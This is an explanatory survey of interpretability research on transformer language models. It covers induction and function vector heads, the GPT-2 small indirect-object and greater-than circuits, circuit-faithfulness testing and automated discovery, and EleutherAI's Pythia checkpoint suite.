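The most direct test was ablation, in which the group removed heads one at a time and measured the score again, more than 50,000 times in all. In the attention-only toy models, almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads through the end of training. But the group did not have these ablations for its full-scale models. Testing a model 1,000 times larger takes about 10,000 times as much computation, by the paper's estimate.

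### Evidence by size of model

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

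The grade drops when MLPs are present because heads and MLPs can interact. Removing a head may disrupt neurons just because its usual output is missing from their input, which makes the head look more important than it is.

The evidence for large models consisted of similarities to the toy models and examples of individual heads. The curves for the 13-billion-parameter model looked like those for the toy models, and some of its induction heads did more than copy. One attended to the matching word in another language while the model translated a sentence. Another worked on lines such as "March snake: 0", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. This head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. Both heads also met the definition based on random tokens. A few examples can show that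 induction heads are capable of abstract matching, but they can't show how much of a model's in-context learning depends on these heads.

The paper also described a rival explanation. The sudden change might be the point at which a model learns to combine heads in different layers. Induction heads would then be one of several results, and larger models would have room for more of the others.

### Function vector heads

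An alternative mechanism emerged from work on larger open models. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model forms an internal representation of the task that its prompt demonstrates. They used models with 6 to 70 billion parameters and more than 40 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. Their method is a form of activation patching:

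1. Run prompts that each contain ten correct examples of a task, and average each head's output at the final token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Run the shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer.

The heads with the highest average scores across tasks are now called function vector heads. Todd and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and summed their average outputs for a task to get what they called a function vector. When they added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, GPT-J often performed the task without any examples.

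| Model | Accuracy with no examples | After adding the function vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These are averages over six tasks, and they count only questions that the model could answer when it had ten examples.

An induction head copies an answer, whereas a function vector specifies the operation for later layers to perform. The vector can't simply shift one word's representation to another's, as the antonym task shows. If adding a fixed vector turned "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", adding it twice would lead back to the start, so the vector would have to be zero. Later layers must therefore do part of the computation. Consistent with this, adding the vector near the end of the model had almost no effect.

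Function vector heads are easy to confuse with induction heads. They attend mainly to the answers in the prompt's examples, and an induction head would too, because the prompt ends with a colon and each example's answer comes right after one. But Todd and colleagues found that some function vector heads did not show the induction pattern on other repeated text.

### Removing both kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two mechanisms in twelve models: seven from the Pythia suite (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), the four sizes of GPT-2, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They gave every head an induction score, based on repeated random tokens, and a function vector score, based on Todd and colleagues' method.

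The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score were mostly different heads. Seven models had no overlap, and the others had 5–15%. The two scores were still related. A typical function vector head had a higher induction score than at least 90% of the model's heads, and a typical induction head had a higher function vector score than at least 90% of them.

They then ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads, replacing each head's output with its average. They measured few-shot accuracy, with ten examples in each prompt, on 19 tasks they had not used to identify the function vector heads. Removing function vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did.

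Some of that damage could have come from heads that act as both induction heads and function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran a second round in which, when removing one type, they kept any head that ranked in the top 2% for the other. They also measured Olsson and colleagues' score, which they renamed the token-loss difference.

| Measure | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
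| Few-shot accuracy | At 70 million parameters, both kinds of head matter about equally | Above 1 billion, removing induction heads does about as much damage as removing random heads, and removing function vector heads does clearly more |
| Token-loss difference | Below 160 million, removing either kind has about the same effect as removing random heads | Above 345 million, induction heads matter more than function vector heads, by a margin that shrinks with size |

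The results for larger models are strong evidence that heads which only perform induction do not drive few-shot learning. They are less informative about heads that show both induction and function vector behaviour. Leaving those heads in place preserves both behaviours, so the experiment can't show which one few-shot learning depends on.

The token-loss result for the smallest models is harder to explain, because Olsson and colleagues had found a clear effect of induction heads in toy models. The smallest Pythia model has only 48 heads, so leaving even one important head in place might hide the effect. The trend with size is also unexplained. Function vector scores did not rise steadily with size, and they were low in Llama 2, one of the two largest models.

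### Two measures of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues knew that "in-context learning" usually meant few-shot learning, but they chose the loss measure because it was more general and did not depend on a choice of tasks. They expected it to correlate with few-shot performance on average. Three facts that were overlooked or discovered later explain why the two measures diverge.

Ordinary text is very repetitive. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, found that copying the token that followed an earlier matching pair of tokens would correctly predict 31.7% of the tokens in their training text, which came from the same corpus as Pythia's. Loss is averaged over all tokens, so it largely rewards copying. A task such as naming capitals, however, needs an answer that isn't in the prompt.

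The loss measure also subtracts one position's loss from another's, so damage that is equal at both positions cancels out. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations in three models in the 3-billion-parameter class and measured the damage at each position. Removing function vector heads raised the loss by a roughly constant amount after the early part of the text, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. In the ordinary model of the three, removing function vector heads did more damage even late in the text, yet removing induction heads lowered the score on this measure more. In all three models, removing function vector heads also reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, which matches Yin and Steinhardt's result.

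Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that, after the sudden change during training, the in-context learning score was about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters. They found this strange because larger models are much better at few-shot tasks. They traced most of the larger models' advantage to the first ten tokens of a text, which the score misses because it starts at the 50th token.

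Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the most important reason for the disagreement, ahead of the overlap between the heads and the earlier focus on small models. This seems right, because on the loss measure, induction heads matter more than function vector heads in their larger models, consistent with Olsson and colleagues. The conflict is over whether results on that measure carry over to few-shot learning. But mattering more than function vector heads doesn't show that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, even as measured by loss.

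### Whether function vector heads need induction heads first

Induction heads could still matter for few-shot learning if they help other heads form. Yin and Steinhardt tracked individual heads during Pythia's training and found that induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Many of the function vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose, but no head changed from a function vector head into an induction head.

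They suggested that induction is a simpler mechanism from which models develop the more effective function vector mechanism. This fits the timing, but some function vector heads never had high induction scores. They also considered whether function vector heads might combine induction with something else, so that their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. The ablations are evidence against this, because removing function vector heads with little induction behaviour still hurt performance a great deal.

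To test the connection, Şahin and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same text. For one of them, they ignored the prediction error on every token that induction could have supplied, so training did little to reward copying.

| | Ordinary training | Copying discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Heads whose prefix-matching score ever passed 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
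| Accuracy on 34 few-shot tasks that call for new answers | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, with the correct answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The last row matters because a model can score well by copying on tasks with only a few possible answers, where the correct one often appears among the examples. A control model whose training ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, still repeated random tokens with 93.5% accuracy at step 5,000, so the loss of copying came from which tokens the training ignored rather than how many.

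In the model with little copying, function vector heads still formed and remained important for the tasks. So this kind of few-shot learning doesn't require many strong induction heads to appear abruptly. A weaker version of Yin and Steinhardt's suggestion could still be true, because some prefix matching remained. The accuracies were also low, and most of the evidence comes from one model size, although a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

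In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added short repeated sequences of random tokens to the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. This made induction heads more active but did not reliably improve few-shot performance. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on a set of simple function tasks. Yet removing the strongest induction heads hurt in-context learning more than removing random heads did. Sabry and Belz chose those heads by their induction behaviour, so some may have been function vector heads too.

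### The part of the finding that transferred

Induction heads also appear in larger models. Tom Lieberum applied the 2022 definition to public models and found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, including versions with 1.6 and 2.7 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt found similar induction scores across their twelve models. These heads may work differently from those in toy models, however, because Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of the second, position-based algorithm that the 2021 paper had described as possible.

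The claim about how much induction heads contribute in small models did not hold as stated in larger ones, and no single figure seems likely to replace it. Their contribution depends on how it is measured, as the ablations show, and on how the model was trained. Kapl and colleagues studied three models, two of which reuse layers, either by copying them during training or by running them repeatedly. Those two relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did.

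Copying also varies between models in ways that size doesn't explain. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models invented word endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many", showed them three of the four combinations, and asked for the fourth. Six models strongly favoured copying the ending from the closest example, and eight favoured the correct combination. Pythia copied even at 12 billion parameters, while a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion combined the endings correctly. In OLMo-2 7B, accuracy passed chance only after about 1.5 trillion training tokens, five times as many as Pythia received. Pythia, on which so much of this research depends, may therefore be a poor guide to how newer models use their prompts. Disabling the heads that most favoured copying did not remove the preference for it, so a few heads can't account for that preference.

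Even heads in a well-defined group may have opposing effects, so ablating them all together can make little difference even when individual heads have large effects. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) examined candidate function vector heads in three Pythia models and found that some supported the correct answer while others suppressed it. On one task in the 410-million-parameter model, removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%. Removing both groups left the average preference for the correct answer almost unchanged because their effects cancelled out.

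The looser idea of induction, in which heads match meanings instead of exact tokens, has held up better than the claim about how much in-context learning induction heads explain. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes "concept induction" heads that carry a word's meaning during translation and function vector heads that help to set the output language. The models need both to translate. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports heads in several models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that work much like induction heads but pass on the operation "add one" instead of a token. These results suggest that large models reuse the basic arrangement for other purposes and also have mechanisms that the toy models lacked.

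Olsson and colleagues noted that the two-layer attention-only model had no plausible mechanism for the improvement other than induction heads, which is partly why induction heads accounted for nearly all of it. The attention-only toy models therefore could not have shown how much other mechanisms would contribute in larger models.

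## GPT-2 small and its indirect-object circuit

The toy transformers were simple enough to analyse by hand, but researchers had trained them only for that purpose. GPT-2 small was the next step up. It has an MLP in every layer and writes passable English, and OpenAI published it for reasons unrelated to interpretability. In November 2022, Wang and colleagues traced how it completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. The 26-head circuit they found became the field's standard example, and much of the later argument about how to test circuits has been about it.

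### A release in stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 as a family of four models but published only the smallest, fearing that people would use the largest to produce fake news. At first it also withheld the code and training data, which Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) calls unusual. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. In May, OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time while it and its research partners studied possible misuse.

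| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 12 | 768 |
| May | 355 million | 24 | 1,024 |
| August | 774 million | 36 | 1,280 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 48 | 1,600 |

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. When it released the largest model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and hoped the weights would help people build detectors for machine-written text.

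Anyone could download the GPT-2 models, and the smallest ran on a laptop. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, call GPT-2 small's size ideal for low-level study because some of their experiments needed a lot of computation. Researchers also had less reason to start again with another model once TransformerLens supported GPT-2 small and a few groups had described some of its attention heads.

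GPT-2 small has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each, but sources give different parameter counts for the same weights. OpenAI first announced 117 million, a miscount it later corrected to 124 million. Some papers still repeat the old figure, and others leave out the embeddings and give 80 or 85 million.

OpenAI never released WebText, the collection of web pages on which it trained GPT-2. Outsiders built an imitation, OpenWebText, but they can't check how often a particular phrase appeared in the real training data. OpenAI also didn't release the intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can't study how a circuit developed during the training of the original GPT-2 small.

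### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist was one of the first outsiders to study GPT-2's internals. The 2020 post *interpreting GPT* introduced the logit lens. A model normally applies its unembedding matrix only to the residual stream after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same matrix after every layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there.

In the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, the early layers gave nonsense or crude guesses, but the guesses usually approached the final prediction well before the last layer. After "model with 175", for instance, the middle layers' top guess was "million", although the final prediction was a comma. The post suggests two reasons why this works. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the layers can easily keep using the same directions for the same things. Training also penalised large weights, which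 favours many small changes over one big one.

The post first concluded that the model discards its input almost immediately. Readers pointed out that this claim relied on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions, which depends on their order. With the order reversed, the jump after the first layer was much smaller, and a rare word such as "plasma" stayed visible for many layers.

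How well the logit lens works also depends on the model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that on GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, applies a small trained correction at each layer.

### The task

Wang and colleagues, who worked mainly at the non-profit Redwood Research, wanted a task that was natural English and also had a simple solution. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Its next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A short procedure gives the answer:

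1. Find all the names in the sentence.
2. Discard any name that appears twice.
3. Output the one that remains.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested GPT-2 small on prompts generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable. The correct name's average probability was only 49%, because other words can also follow the final "to".

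### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for everything that comes later. If the answer changes, the head may have affected the logits itself, or it may have affected another head that did. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate the two. To measure how much a head directly affects some later part of the model, called the receiver, they did the following:

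1. They ran the original prompt and a second prompt with three unrelated names in the same template, and saved the activations from both.
2. They ran the original prompt again, giving the head its output from the second prompt and holding every other head at its original output. The MLPs recomputed as usual. They recorded what the receiver's activation would now be.
3. They ran the original prompt once more, overwrote only the receiver with the recorded value, and let everything after it compute normally.

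The resulting change in the logit difference measures the direct connection, because step 2 blocks every route through another head. The receiver can be the final residual stream or the queries, keys or values of a later head. Wang and colleagues started at the logits, found the few heads that affected them directly, then looked for the heads that affected those, and so on back to the input.

### The seven classes of heads

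The 26 heads fall into these classes:

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Attend to "went" and signal the same repeat |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Steer later heads away from "John" |
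| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Take over if the name movers are missing |

(The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, here "John".)

The induction heads match the second "John" with the record at "went", as they would in a toy model. A toy model would then predict "went", but in this circuit the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John". Heads 5.5 and 6.9 still behave like ordinary induction heads on repeated random tokens, so they seem to have more than one use.

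The name movers were the easiest to verify. Wang and colleagues calculated what each of the three heads would output if it attended only to a given name. For all three, that name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers in two ways, by passing on the repeated name or by passing on its location. To separate these, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered prompts. Swapping the first two names inverts the location but not the name, and substituting random names removes the name but keeps the location. The resulting logit differences were:

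| Information about the name | Correct location | Inverted location |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these numbers fairly well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × location + 0.99 × name

A correct signal is coded as 1, an inverted signal as −1 and a random name as 0. The location signal affects the logit difference more than twice as much as the name signal does. The location signal appears to be relative, since adding text at the start of the prompt left the logit difference unchanged.

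Wang and colleagues did not explain how the S-inhibition heads find the second "John", and they left the MLPs out of the circuit. Removing any one MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all the MLPs after the first turned the logit difference negative, so they must contribute to the task.

### Backup heads and negative heads

Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they ablated all three name movers, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads began to do the same job. They labelled eight heads as backup name movers. Four of these had already behaved somewhat like name movers before the ablation. The other four varied in their behaviour, and one of them normally copies "John".

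This compensation complicates any method that judges a component by removing it, because the removal changes what the other components do. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. Researchers have since seen similar compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

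The negative name movers also attend to "Mary", but they make the model less likely to predict it. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads limit the penalty for confident mistakes. When the researchers ablated the name movers, the negative heads suppressed "Mary" less, and head 10.7 began to promote it slightly.

### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a good circuit. M denotes the whole model, C the circuit and F the average logit difference.

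Faithfulness requires the circuit alone to perform like the full model. The model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit can pass this test while missing parts that the model uses. If a model had two redundant mechanisms, either one would be enough. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same set of heads K:

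incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, far too many to try. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small scores, but a search that built up subsets to raise the score found some as high as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes and did not show what the circuit was missing. The paper acknowledges that the circuit fails the strict form of this test.

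Minimality requires every head in the circuit to affect the result in at least one situation. With all four S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24, and restoring head 8.10 alone raised it to 1.01. Every head passed, but some did so narrowly, and the weakest changed the result by about 1% of the model's logit difference.

A comparison in the paper shows that faithfulness alone proves little. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit did. As with the docstring circuit, leaving out harmful heads raises the logit difference. Removing just the two negative heads from the full circuit raised it from 3.10 to 4.07, higher than the whole model's.

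### The same circuit, measured differently

The 87% also depends on how the researchers did the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with small changes to the method. Some versions gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the correct name a larger lead over the wrong name than the whole model did. In versions that gave scores below 0%, the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely.

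| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole components | Higher |
| Substitute activations from one other prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ignore which token position each head works at | Lower |
| Use only prompts that name the giver first ("John and Mary") | Higher than with the other order |
| Take the average over more prompts | Higher |
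| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

The last change can alter the score substantially. In an invented example, the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Both pairs average 3, so comparing the averages gives 100%. Scoring each prompt separately gives 200% and 80%, which average 140%. The actual scores on individual prompts also varied widely, so a circuit that matches the model on average can be far off on many sentences.

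Miller and colleagues don't conclude that the scores are meaningless. Different ablations can test different things. Replacing outputs with zeros removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit must include whatever supplies it. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences keeps that information and tests only how the model picks the name. This difference justifies some of the variation in scores, provided that researchers state what they are testing, but it doesn't explain why the number of prompts in the average should matter.

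The size of a circuit similarly depends on the faithfulness threshold chosen. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), a conventionally trained model needed 1,000 connections to reach 85% faithfulness on this task, 4,000 to reach 90% and 16,000 to reach 95%. Any claim that a behaviour uses only a small part of a model therefore needs to include the threshold.

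### Prompts that should defeat the algorithm

If the model works by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives something. GPT-2 small then rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead did not increase errors. The group had used the circuit to predict this weakness, although they acknowledged that people could have found it without the circuit.

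The model still got most of these prompts right, which the three-step procedure can't explain. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the isolated circuit on similar prompts and found that it did better than the full model.

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 |
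| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The test itself caused this result. In the original prompts only "John" repeats, so the circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John", and the ablation removes their activity everywhere else. In the new prompts the whole model also detects that "Mary" repeats, and S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the two names. In the isolated circuit only the signal about "John" remains, so the test effectively supplies the name to suppress.

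Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the new prompts and found ones that used all the original heads and most of the same connections (overlaps of 92% and 85%). They take this as good evidence that the circuit generalises. The result supports the list of heads, but the description of what the heads jointly compute holds only for the original kind of prompt.

Even for those prompts, the model may not use a single mechanism. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt by finding which earlier outputs cause each head to attend where it does. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into distinct groups, largely by the order of the names, and the same heads received different signals in different groups. This could help explain why Miller and colleagues' scores changed with name order.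 In Pythia's 160-million-parameter model, the circuits depended more on small changes in wording.

### The greater-than circuit

Hanna and colleagues applied path patching to a task that depends mainly on MLPs. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 32. They measured the total probability of valid end years minus the total for invalid ones, and GPT-2 small scored 81.7%.

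In the comparison prompts, the start year ends in 01, which makes almost any end year valid. The greater-than circuit has seven attention heads and the MLPs of layers 8 to 11. The heads attend to the last two digits of the start year, such as "32", and copy them to the end of the sentence. The MLPs then raise the logits of larger numbers, with MLPs 9 and 10 favouring all later years and MLP 11 favouring roughly the next 50. Two of the seven heads, 5.5 and 6.9, also belong to the indirect-object circuit.

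When only this circuit received the real start year, the score was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When everything except the circuit received it, the score fell to −36.6%.

No single neuron in MLP 10 could do the comparison, because the correct cutoff depends on the start year. Each neuron raises the scores of some years and lowers those of others in a fixed pattern, and its activation changes only the strength of that pattern. The summed outputs of the ten most important neurons roughly produced the cutoff.

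The circuit also worked on other prompts, such as a price range from $17YY to another four-digit price starting with 17, where YY stands for any two digits. But it also activated on some prompts where the correct answer was a smaller number. GPT-2 small still predicted larger numbers when a sentence gave the end year first and left the start year to be filled in, or when it used BC dates. When a prompt began "17YY is smaller than 17", the model did not use the circuit and repeated YY. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and a general grasp of numbers. They found that the model arranges its representations of years in numerical order, but removing that arrangement made little difference, so they couldn't show that the comparison depends on it.

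### Automating the search

Finding these circuits took months of skilled work. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) divided the process into choosing a task, choosing the units to study, and patching repeatedly to remove whatever is unnecessary. They automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC.

ACDC treats the model as a network of connections, about 32,000 in GPT-2 small. Starting at the output and working backwards, it replaces what passes along one connection with the value from a corrupted prompt. It then measures how far the predictions have moved from the full model's, using KL divergence. If G is the full model, H the circuit so far and τ a threshold that the researcher sets, ACDC deletes the connection when:

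KL(G, H without the connection) − KL(G, H) < τ

A higher threshold leaves a smaller circuit.

To test ACDC, Conmy and colleagues needed circuits that people had already found by hand, and used those for the indirect-object task, greater-than and Python docstrings. On greater-than, ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which Hanna and colleagues had found. On the indirect-object task, one run recovered only heads from the known circuit. But ACDC missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very low, because it keeps what helps to match a single measure. Its results also changed considerably with the measure and the type of corrupted prompt.

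This approach treats published circuits as correct, and Conmy and colleagues warned that they contain mistakes. The manual indirect-object circuit has 1,041 connections, some of them probably unnecessary, so an algorithm that improved on it would score lower. Miller and colleagues found a related problem in tiny transformers whose exact algorithm is known. ACDC and two rival methods seemed to fail on them because the reference circuits were defined by replacing activations with zeros, while the methods replaced them with activations from other prompts. When the reference circuits were defined with the same replacement as the methods, all three methods recovered them perfectly.

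### GPT-2 small in 2025 and 2026

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which doesn't compare results with a known circuit in most of its tests. One part ranks methods for finding circuits. Each method produces circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards, and its score is the circuits' average distance from perfect faithfulness, so 0 is best. The benchmark has four tasks and includes GPT-2 small and three newer models.

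GPT-2 small gets 92% on the indirect-object task, but no more than 10% on arithmetic or multiple-choice questions. It can therefore take part in only one of the four tasks. The scores on that task suggest a further problem with relying on it:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion) | Gemma-2 (2 billion) | Llama-3.1 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
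| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching, averaged over several steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

On GPT-2 small, the three real methods perform almost identically. On Qwen-2.5, one is far better than the others, and exact patching, which narrowly wins on GPT-2 small, comes last. Exact patching is slow, so Mueller and colleagues gave it fewer examples, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Even so, tests on GPT-2 small alone would have given no reason to prefer the method that did best overall.

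Mueller and colleagues warn that repeated work on the same tasks can produce methods tuned to a narrow set of examples. They chose two of their tasks because interpretability researchers had rarely or never studied them, and they keep a private test set with names and objects that don't appear in the public one. They also warn that GPT-2 small may use different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data. A public competition has since used the benchmark. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), successful approaches included combining several methods and filtering out components whose effects were unstable.

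The circuit's fame also makes it less useful as a test, because an AI system that appears to discover it may only have memorized it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads and gives several head numbers, citing published accounts but wrongly crediting the work to Anthropic.

Wang and colleagues had defended the narrow focus in advance by comparing GPT-2 small to a model organism in biology, a species that scientists study closely because much of what they learn applies to others. The backup heads are a fair example of what close study can reveal, since few people would have looked for them without a detailed account of what the name movers do. But the comparison depends on how much of what is learned applies to other models, and the group's brief look at GPT-2 medium gave mixed results. As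 in GPT-2 small, only a few heads affected the logits directly, but some of them attended to neither name.

Researchers still choose the task for practical reasons. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses sparse autoencoder features to study the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, cites the single-word answers, easily varied templates and existing literature as reasons for using the task. The model answered 79.7% of the prompts correctly in that study, which leaves about one in five for studying failure. Wang and colleagues reported a much higher 99.3%, but they counted only whether the model ranked the correct name above the other one.

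## The Pythia suite and its training checkpoints

OpenAI did not release GPT-2's intermediate checkpoints or training data, so nobody outside the company can check when the model's name mover heads appeared or which text led to them. In 2023 EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of models built for studying such questions.

### What earlier families lacked

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) sets out the requirements for a family of models that researchers can use to compare sizes and follow training. The models and their training data should be publicly available. Each model should have many checkpoints, each linked to the exact text the model had seen by then. The models should also cover a wide range of sizes and otherwise differ as little as possible.

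No existing family met all these conditions. Meta had released only two checkpoints for some of its OPT models and had not released their training data. BLOOM, a multilingual family, had eight checkpoints per model, but when training went wrong, its developers rewound and skipped the text responsible, so its models saw slightly different data. The GPT-Neo models differed in tokeniser, architecture and order of data, although researchers often treated them as a consistent series. If a large GPT-Neo model has a mechanism that a small one lacks, any of these differences could be the reason.

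Pythia models come in eight sizes. EleutherAI trained one set of eight on the Pile, its own collection of English text from 22 sources, and a second set on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. Within each set, every model was trained on the same text in the same order.

| Model | Parameters outside the embeddings | Layers | Attention heads | GPU-hours to train | Storage for all checkpoints |
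|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 19 million | 6 | 48 | 510 | 22 GB |
| 160M | 85 million | 12 | 144 | 1,030 | 50 GB |
| 410M | 302 million | 24 | 384 | 2,540 | 125 GB |
| 1B | 806 million | 16 | 128 | 4,830 | 312 GB |
| 1.4B | 1.2 billion | 24 | 384 | 7,120 | 436 GB |
| 2.8B | 2.5 billion | 32 | 1,024 | 14,240 | 855 GB |
| 6.9B | 6.4 billion | 32 | 1,024 | 33,500 | 2.11 TB |
| 12B | 11.3 billion | 36 | 1,440 | 72,300 | 3.65 TB |

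The 160M model has the same width, number of layers and number of heads as GPT-2 small. The 1B model has fewer layers than the 410M model and a third as many heads in total, which matters for any claim that some kind of head becomes more common with size. In November 2023 EleutherAI added models with 14 and 31 million parameters because researchers had asked for them, according to a copy of the project's documentation kept by Ecosyste.ms.

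### Checkpoints and batches

Each training step used a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. Training ran for 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. EleutherAI saved each model before training began, at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. That makes 1 + 10 + 143 = 154 checkpoints per model.

The checkpoints are very closely spaced at the start of training and further apart soon afterwards. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed in their larger models after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In Pythia, that range runs from about step 1,200 to step 2,400 and contains only one checkpoint, at step 2,000. The suite can therefore show that induction heads appeared around this point but gives little detail about how they formed.

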